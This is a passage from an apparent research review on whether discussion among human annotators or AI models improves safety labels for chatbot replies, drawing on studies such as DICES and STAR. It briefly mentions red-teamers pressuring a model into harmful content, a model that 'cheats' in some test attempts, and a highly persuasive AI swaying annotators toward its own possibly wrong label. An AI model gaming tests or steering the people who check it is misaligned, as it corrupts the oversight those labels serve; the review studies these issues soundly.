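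To increase diversity, Flechtner had models adopt viewpoints drawn from real participants' answers. This raised the starting distance to 27.7, above the human level, but DRI still did not improve. The models came to agree more about the considerations while their policy rankings did not change. In the assemblies, by contrast, people's rankings moved more than their views of the considerations. The models seemed to adjust their reasons to fit their conclusions, although this pilot covered only three topics and two models.

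If the same thing happens in safety labelling, a panel of models could produce a polite, well-reasoned discussion of whether AI systems should list poisonous mixtures, even though no model started from the helpline worker's position. A developer reading the transcript might think the panel had considered and answered the helpline worker's objection.

Supporters of model discussions can reply that DRI measures consistency, so a low score does not undermine the gains on questions with a known answer, and many labelling disputes concern such questions. They can also point out that the models had only two rounds of discussion and no special training. Flechtner accepts that other training or prompting might produce better results, and that the findings on individual topics are only suggestive.

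Flechtner accepts some uses of models in deliberation, such as summarising arguments or prompting someone to reflect on a point she has missed, as long as people still decide what counts as a good reason. Khadar's Socratic model fits this description when it asks an annotator to explain her label, but less well when it approves the label, because participants took its approval as a sign that they had reasoned correctly.

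### When the model is the better persuader

Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people to donate real money. The study did not test labelling, and a persuasive system can be wrong. But if a model with similar abilities argues with annotators, far more of them are likely to change their labels than after reading another crowdworker's reason. As with the expert counterarguments in MicroTalk, the effect on accuracy depends on what share of the changes are corrections.

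Suppose five annotators are each right about 60% of replies, so that their majority is right 68.3% of the time. A model argues for its own label and wins over half of those who had chosen the other one. When the model is right, each annotator's accuracy rises to 80% and the majority's to 94.2%. When it is wrong, the figures fall to 30% and 16.3%. The result depends on how often the model is right:

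| Model's own accuracy | Majority's accuracy after the model argues |
|---|---|
| 80% | 78.6% |
| 50% | 55.3% |

In the first case, the model improves the labels, but the panel does no better than the model would have done alone, and adding annotators hardly changes this. In the second, the annotators would have done better without the model. In either case, five matching labels would look like strong evidence, even though all five annotators had heard the same argument from the same source.

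A developer could reduce the risk by having the model argue for a randomly chosen side, or for both sides in turn, so that its skill at arguing does not always favour its own opinion. Instructing it to ask questions may also help, but Khadar's model sometimes argued for a label despite such instructions. Keeping the labels annotators chose before the conversation would at least show how many moved towards the model's view.

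Which annotators talk to the model also matters. Sending only those who disagree with the majority would be cheapest. Khadar and colleagues warn that people with unusual but legitimate views would then do more work, possibly for the same pay, while facing a model whose training data reflects more common views. The helpline worker would have to defend "unsafe" against a tireless and highly persuasive model, while the four colleagues who chose "safe" would not have to defend their label.

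## What argument exchange can and cannot do for safety labels

Some projects have annotators discuss disputed safety labels, while others count votes or leave hard cases to a senior reviewer. Whether more argument would help depends on how annotators decide on these labels and what they disagree about.

### How projects make safety labels now

Developers usually start from a written policy, and people or language models then judge individual items. Oesterling and colleagues cite OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models as documents that define harmful output.

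*Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training guardrail models, used both. Twelve people produced 86,736 annotations, with at least three per item, and agreed about 74% of the time. They labelled each whole conversation as safe or unsafe by majority vote. A conversation can be unsafe because of the user's request even if the model refused it, so the replies needed separate labels. A reply counted as safe if the annotators had voted the conversation safe; otherwise, a jury of language models decided whether the reply was harmful. Any harmful reply in a conversation that most annotators thought was safe therefore never reached the jury.

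Projects also label the actions of AI agents. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), three annotators from a pool of six judged whether each of 84 actions was safe. They were unanimous on 70 and split two to one on 14. Reviewers settled the unresolved cases across the whole benchmark. The project stored the reviewers' decisions separately from the annotators' labels, so the original disagreements are still visible.

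Some recent projects use discussion to settle disagreements between annotators. *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, has pairs of annotators discuss their disagreements live in its first two stages, and a senior researcher decides if they can't agree. In the third stage, three annotators vote on each of 3,600 items, and the researcher decides only the 152 on which all three differ. For *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026), two annotators both labelled 45 of 450 responses and settled every disagreement by discussion. Under their guidelines, talk about a risk counted as safe unless the response recommended or normalised the dangerous action. Automated judges consistently failed to make this distinction, which matters, for example, when a parent asks which cleaners not to mix.

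Annotators have also used a rule close to the one in the household cleaners example. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), which has language models debate the safety of replies, annotators judged whether a reply would materially help someone cause harm. They put borderline replies in a middle "suspicious" band, and disagreement could trigger another inspection.

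Language models can apply a written rule without human help, but unevenly. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, gave four models one rule at a time, such as a rule against offensive wording, the writer's harmful intent, or instructions that someone could follow. On a set of online comments, GPT-5.2 caught 92% of the unsafe items when "unsafe" meant any kind of harm, but only 33% of those that broke the intent rule. On the other three datasets, it caught 38%, 90% and 73% of the items that broke the intent rule. When a text broke only the intent rule or only the instructions rule, models often gave the same verdict under both.

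These figures are approximate, because the reference labels came from another model's scores and fixed thresholds, which the researchers checked against human judgements on a sample. But the problem is important for argument exchange, because if several models all confuse harmful intent with usable instructions, their labels will match and the mistake will never come up for discussion.

### What crowds and experts disagree about

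The DICES collection (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) records disagreement about safety in unusual detail. *DICES Dataset* (2023) introduced it to show how perceptions of safety vary between groups of people. In the conversations, people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply, and annotators judged the chatbot's last message. One part contains 990 conversations, labelled by 173 annotators in the United States and India, with an average of 72 responses per question according to *SimBench* (2025). In the other part, 123 annotators in the United States each labelled all 350 conversations.

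Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, compared the crowd's labels for the 350 conversations with those of trust-and-safety experts, who write safety guidelines and oversee evaluations. They left out 19 annotators whose work looked careless. The majority vote of the other 104 differed from the expert label on 34% of the conversations:

| | Expert label: safe | Expert label: unsafe |
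|---|---|---|
| Crowd majority: safe | 46% | 30% |
| Crowd majority: unsafe | 4% | 20% |

The crowd majority missed 60% of the conversations that the experts called unsafe. Recruiting more people would not help much, since 104 annotators are already far more than the usual three to five.

The expert labels may be wrong. In *A Case for Moving Beyond “Gold Data” in AI Safety Evaluation* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), one expert labelled each conversation and five others then verified the label. People who check an existing label may be more likely to choose it than people who label from scratch. The researchers also had no information about the experts' backgrounds, and they prefer to treat the expert and crowd labels as products of different kinds of knowledge. Experts know the company's policies, while the crowd has a wider range of personal experience.

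The reasons annotators gave support this interpretation. Experts cited bias about inherited attributes more than twice as often as the crowd did. The crowd more often cited harmful advice, or a chatbot that accepted abuse from the user. Both groups cited the company's policy rules at similar rates, but for rather different conversations. In one example, a user talked happily about setting off fireworks on the Fourth of July and the chatbot joined in. The experts labelled this unsafe because fireworks are regulated goods.

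An expert could explain the rule on regulated goods in one message, and annotators could then apply it to later conversations. But crowdworkers who argued only with each other would be unlikely to discover it. Wang and colleagues point out that a company's policy may rest on sensitive or internal information that crowdworkers don't have. The annotators could all agree that the fireworks conversation is harmless and have no way to know that the policy treats it differently.

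### The rules that annotators follow in practice

Oesterling and colleagues try to find out why annotators disagree without asking them. They infer each annotator's implicit safety policy, meaning the rules that best explain their labels. They developed the method on BeaverTails, a safety dataset of questions and model replies, and began with labels from five language models.

The researchers first measured how often the models disagreed about replies in a category that covers drugs, weapons and banned substances. Any two models gave conflicting labels to 10 to 20% of the items. The researchers estimate that 3,000 to 6,000 labels could change if different people relabelled the dataset, assuming that people disagree at least as much as the models did.

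The method has three steps:

1. A language model lists the words and phrases in the dataset that are relevant to safety. Software merges similar ones, which leaves 483 concepts, such as "ammunition".
2. The software records which concepts appear in each text, about ten on average. It records only that a concept is present, not whether it is harmful.
3. For each annotator, the software fits a simple model that predicts "safe" unless certain concepts appear. One version adds up weights for the concepts. The other produces rules, such as "unsafe if the text mentions a toxic gas and gives quantities".

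The project team can then compare two annotators' rules directly. If one annotator's rules mention toxic gases and the other's don't, the team can check whether that difference explains their disagreement.

The simple models predicted the five language models' labels with 71 to 83% accuracy on new BeaverTails items and 74 to 80% on a second dataset. In a test with known answers, the researchers instructed one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the method recovered the difference from the labels alone. They also edited unsafe texts to remove the concepts that seemed responsible. The original annotator's new label matched the prediction for most of the edited texts, although some edits had only added a disclaimer.

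The method would be worse at finding dangerous items than its accuracy suggests. The version that produces rules identified only 47% of the BeaverTails items that one of the models had labelled unsafe. Annotators were evidently reacting to features that the rules did not include, so a project should treat the rules as only a partial explanation of a dispute.

When the researchers applied the method to the human labels in DICES, they found several causes of disagreement that a vote would hide. Some annotators had judged the whole conversation instead of the chatbot's reply. Others thought it unsafe for a chatbot to respond to a user's harmful statement by changing the subject or asking a follow-up question about it. The instructions did not settle whether either response is safe, so the developer needs to decide.

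### Can annotators explain their own labels?

Oesterling and colleagues also object to asking for reasons because people's explanations may be rationalisations. Psychologists have found that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision, and a language model's stated reasoning may be just as unreliable.

This is a serious problem for diagnosing a disagreement, but a less serious one for an argument exchange. Suppose an annotator flags the reply about cleaners because the words "poisonous gas" alarm her, and afterwards notices that the reply gives quantities that aren't on the bottles. If she cites the quantities as her reason, she is wrong about how she decided, but they may still be a good reason to call the reply unsafe. Her colleagues can check that reason against the text and the policy without knowing how she reached her decision.

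Annotators also have reasons that the policy leaves out. *Just a Strange Pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) studied 5,372 optional comments from people who judged the safety of 1,000 AI-generated images. The form asked about bias, sexual content and violence, but annotators also wrote about fear, disgust, distorted faces and images that didn't match the prompt. One was frightened by red paint that most people would take for blood. Annotators generally rated an image as more harmful to others than to themselves.

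A distorted face may upset someone without breaking any rule. Annotators could raise such reasons in a discussion, but they would still have to decide whether those reasons count. If they add their own standards during the discussion, their final labels may be better informed but measure something other than compliance with the policy. A project could ask annotators for the policy verdict and record other concerns separately.

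Optional comments are also a poor substitute for argument exchange. A third of the 637 annotators left no comments, while the 90 most active wrote at least 1,890, more than a third of the total. A developer who reads only volunteered comments will hear disproportionately from a small and possibly unusual group.

Some disagreements may depend on the form of the question. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 graduate students judged pairs of replies from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. They rated each reply separately and, at another time, chose the better reply in each pair. Most items that caused serious disagreement in one format did not cause it in the other. But only two people judged each item, so random carelessness could produce much the same pattern. In either case, a project could save money by asking the annotators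 again before it organises a discussion.

### When only one annotator notices the harm

The strongest argument for exchanging reasons about safety labels is that some harms are easy to miss. Suppose the reply about household cleaners is correct except for one line, which recommends rinsing away a spill with a product that reacts with it. Three annotators work independently, and each has a 0.3 probability of noticing. The possible results are:

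| Annotators who notice | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7³ = 34.3% |
| One | 3 × 0.3 × 0.7² = 44.1% |
| Two | 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 18.9% |
| Three | 0.3³ = 2.7% |

At least one annotator notices the harm in the reply 65.7% of the time, but a majority flags it only 21.6% of the time. So in 44.1% of cases, an annotator finds the harm but is outvoted, and the project discards a correct label it paid for. If she could point to the dangerous line, her colleagues might see the harm at once.

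A project could also catch these cases without any discussion by treating one "unsafe" label as enough. That rule would catch more harmful replies than an exchange in which the lone annotator sometimes fails to persuade anyone. But discussion can also filter out false alarms.

To compare the options, suppose 100 of 10,000 replies are harmful, and each annotator flags a harmless reply with probability 0.05. The annotators discuss only replies that exactly one of them has flagged, and the label becomes "unsafe" if that annotator persuades the others.

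| Procedure | Harmful replies flagged, out of 100 | Harmless replies flagged, out of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22 | 72 |
| One "unsafe" label is enough | 66 | 1,412 |
| Discussion; she prevails in half the cases when right and a tenth when wrong | 44 | 206 |
| Discussion; she prevails in half the cases either way | 44 | 742 |

The results depend on whether her colleagues can tell a real harm from a false alarm. If they can, discussion doubles the number of harmful replies the project catches and adds 134 false alarms. If they find her equally persuasive whether or not the harm is real, discussion adds 670 false alarms. This less favourable result is possible, because bad arguments were almost as persuasive as good ones in the early MicroTalk prototypes.

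The best procedure also depends on how bad each error is. With the more favourable discussion, and ignoring the cost of the annotators' time, majority voting is best if a missed harm is less than about six times as bad as a false alarm. Discussion is best from about six to 55 times. Above that, the project should label a reply unsafe if any annotator does. Annotators can't find the right ratio by discussing a reply, because the ratio depends on what the label is for. A false alarm in a test set might waste an engineer's afternoon, while one in a guardrail model's training data could stop many parents from getting a useful warning.

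Finding a rare harm also takes a lot of discussion. In the example, annotators would discuss 1,384 replies, of which only 44 would be harmful. Annotators who spend most of their time dismissing false alarms may become quicker to dismiss harmful replies too.

### The nearest thing to a trial

A limited search found no controlled trial that compares argument exchange with voting on safety labels for AI systems. Judgment Sieve's toxicity experiment tested guidelines that came out of discussions, and it tested them on comments written by people.

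Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, come closest to using an argument exchange for safety labels at scale. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, studied red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model break its rules. In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a model, and each tried to make it break one rule of a content policy. The labelling had three steps:

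1. Two annotators separately rate whether the model broke the rule, on a four-point scale from "definitely not broken" to "definitely broken", and explain their ratings.
2. If the ratings are at least two points apart, a third annotator reads the conversation and both explanations. This person acts as an arbitrator.
3. The arbitrator gives a rating and an explanation. The project keeps all three ratings.

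Weidinger and colleagues describe this procedure as modelling an exchange of arguments in a normative annotation setting. But the first two annotators never read each other's reasons and can't change their ratings. The procedure therefore tests whether reasons help a third person judge, not whether annotators can persuade each other.

The researchers read a sample of the explanations and found them thoughtful. Arbitrators usually weighed both sides and wrote something like a short legal judgment. They often identified the source of the disagreement, such as whether a hateful character in a story "promotes" hate. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the arbitrators' labels were better than a third independent vote would have been. The researchers could test this by showing half the arbitrators the explanations along with the conversation and the other half only the conversation, then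 comparing both groups' labels with labels that experts had settled beforehand.

The threshold for arbitration also misses some important disputes. On a four-point scale, the two middle ratings, "probably a violation" and "probably not a violation", are only one point apart. If two annotators gave the reply to the parent these two ratings, their binary labels would differ, but the case would not go to an arbitrator because the rule covers only larger gaps.

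A year later, the researchers behind *Just a Strange Pic* still described this kind of procedure as an exception in safety labelling.

A trial is still necessary if models replace the people. In a preliminary experiment for *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), language models playing two experts disagreed about the labels of 110 utterances. Simulated debate resolved 100 of these disagreements, but only 24 of the 110 final labels matched the label the real experts had agreed on. When the models started from the experts' own conflicting labels on 336 utterances, they reached the experts' agreed label about half the time.

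### How long the discussions would take

Cicero's average of 225.3 seconds per discussion gives a rough idea of how much annotator time argument would take. Chen and colleagues do not say clearly whether this is the pair's combined time or each person's, so the table includes both. Both estimates are based on the assumption that each disputed item needs one discussion between two trained annotators. The number of items is the 3,000 to 6,000 labels that might change in BeaverTails.

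| | 3,000 items | 6,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator reads a written reason and reconsiders (13.6 seconds) | 11 hours | 23 hours |
| Live discussion, if 225.3 seconds covers both people | 188 hours | 376 hours |
| Live discussion, if each person spends 225.3 seconds | 376 hours | 751 hours |

At Cicero's rate of 50 cents per person per discussion, the live discussions would cost $3,000 to $6,000. Even if fair pay today is several times higher, the total would be modest for a dataset that many developers use.

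Several assumptions probably make the estimate too low. Discussion times in Cicero varied widely, with a standard deviation of 234.8 seconds. Its annotators argued about single sentences, while the conversations in STAR averaged 16 turns. The table also leaves out recruitment, training and the original labels.

The number of disputed items could be larger too. If two annotators disagree on a given share of items, three annotators will split on 1.5 times that share, because two of the three pairs disagree in every two-to-one split. A pairwise rate of 10 to 20% therefore means that 15 to 30% of items need a discussion. A dataset of 30,000 items, the size that the projection for BeaverTails implies, would need 4,500 to 9,000 discussions.

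The cost of having annotators argue is therefore unlikely to rule out the method for a test set or a few thousand difficult items. Cost would be a bigger obstacle for training data with millions of labels, or for items that only expensive specialists can judge.

### Who decides what the policy means

Annotators can discover that a policy is unclear, but they have no authority to change it. In STAR, annotators sometimes disagreed because they read the instructions differently. For example, they disagreed about conversations in which the model followed the rule at first and then produced harmful content under pressure. Some blamed the attacker for tricking the model.

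Two arbitrators with equally good reasons may decide differently, in different conversations, whether a model that was tricked has failed. The developer needs a single answer, which depends on the purpose of the test. A tricked model has still failed if the aim is to find out what a determined attacker can extract, but the developer might reasonably count such cases separately if the aim is to estimate what ordinary users will see.

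People who agree about everything that happened in a test may still need a convention for scoring it, and they can't settle on one just by discussing what happened further. Suppose a model succeeds honestly in four of ten attempts, fails in three and cheats in three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator leaves out the attempts where it cheated, and 70% if cheating counts as success.

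Safety policies contain many choices of this kind, some of them about values. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a constitutional principle under which outputs should encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Annotators could debate whether a reply meets this standard, but any precise definition would favour some people's understanding of equality over others'. Discussion can give the developer the best arguments on each side, but it doesn't make three crowdworkers the right people to choose between them.

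### What the panel doesn't know

Annotators can correct each other's mistakes only if someone on the panel has the relevant knowledge. If none of the three knows that two cleaning products react, they could discuss the case carefully and still agree on the wrong label. STAR uses medical professionals for rules about medical advice and professional fact-checkers for rules about public debate. It also treats personal experience as expertise, so members of a group usually judge conversations in which someone tried to make the model attack that group.

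Having a language model play a specialist may not supply the missing expertise. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, simulated experts tended to agree more when one model played different roles than when different models played the same role. A panel in which one model plays a chemist, a parent and a poison specialist may therefore contain little more knowledge than the model alone.

An expert can settle technical questions in a discussion, but the other annotators may then defer to her on everything. A chemist, for example, can say how much gas a mixture produces, but her training gives her no special authority on whether parents' need for a warning about it outweighs the risk of misuse.

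### The cost to the annotators

Safety labelling can expose annotators to hateful, violent or sexual material, and discussing that material prolongs the exposure. In their comments on AI-generated images, annotators mentioned fear more often than any other emotion (233 times). Some called images of accidents or injured children distressing, and a few mentioned anxiety or mental health. Even images rated as harmless frightened some annotators.

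Discussing disturbing items live exposes annotators to them for longer, and an annotator may also have to explain to a sceptical stranger why something upset her. Written exchanges would reduce this burden. STAR built in breaks and let participants opt out.

When a project matches annotators to the groups under attack, the people most likely to recognise an insult are also the most likely to be hurt by it. Relying on them both to notice the harm and to defend their labels gives them the hardest work. Paying them for the extra time is fair, but it doesn't remove the distress. STAR's use of an arbitrator has some advantage here, because the first two annotators explain their labels once and don't have to argue.

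### Who is missing from the agreed label

A shared label can also hide that a reply is more dangerous to some people than to others. One conversation in DICES begins with a user proposing to look for "the lynching tree". The chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. The experts labelled the reply unsafe, as did 71% of Black, 70% of Latine, 59% of Asian and 44% of White annotators.

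A majority of three randomly chosen Black annotators would label the reply unsafe about 80% of the time, compared with about 41% for three randomly chosen White annotators. An exchange might narrow this gap, because someone who recognises the reference to racist killings can explain it to someone who missed it. But this works only if the panel includes someone who recognises the reference and feels able to speak.

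STAR's results suggest that who judges a reply can affect its label. Annotators from the group under attack said the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for other annotators. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Members of the group were more likely to object to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes, while other annotators more often objected when the model failed to challenge a user's offensive remark.

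*There are no solutions, only trade-offs* (Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant) found that safety annotations contradict each other and that existing aggregation methods don't remove the contradictions. It also found that aggregation erased differences between people who belong to several groups at once. A discussion that ends in consensus could erase the same differences.

Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the distinctive rules of under-represented groups to the majority's, so that the combined policy flags whatever any group considers harmful. This protects minorities from being outvoted, but it has the same weakness as flagging anything that gets one "unsafe" label, because each group can add restrictions but not remove them. The parent might lose a useful warning because one group of annotators found it alarming.

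Keeping the labels from both before and after a discussion would preserve more information, as perspectivists recommend. If most Black annotators flagged the reply about the lynching tree before anyone spoke, a later reader could see whom the danger concerned, whatever label the panel finally chose. This works only if the project asked annotators about their backgrounds and recruited some who would recognise the phrase.
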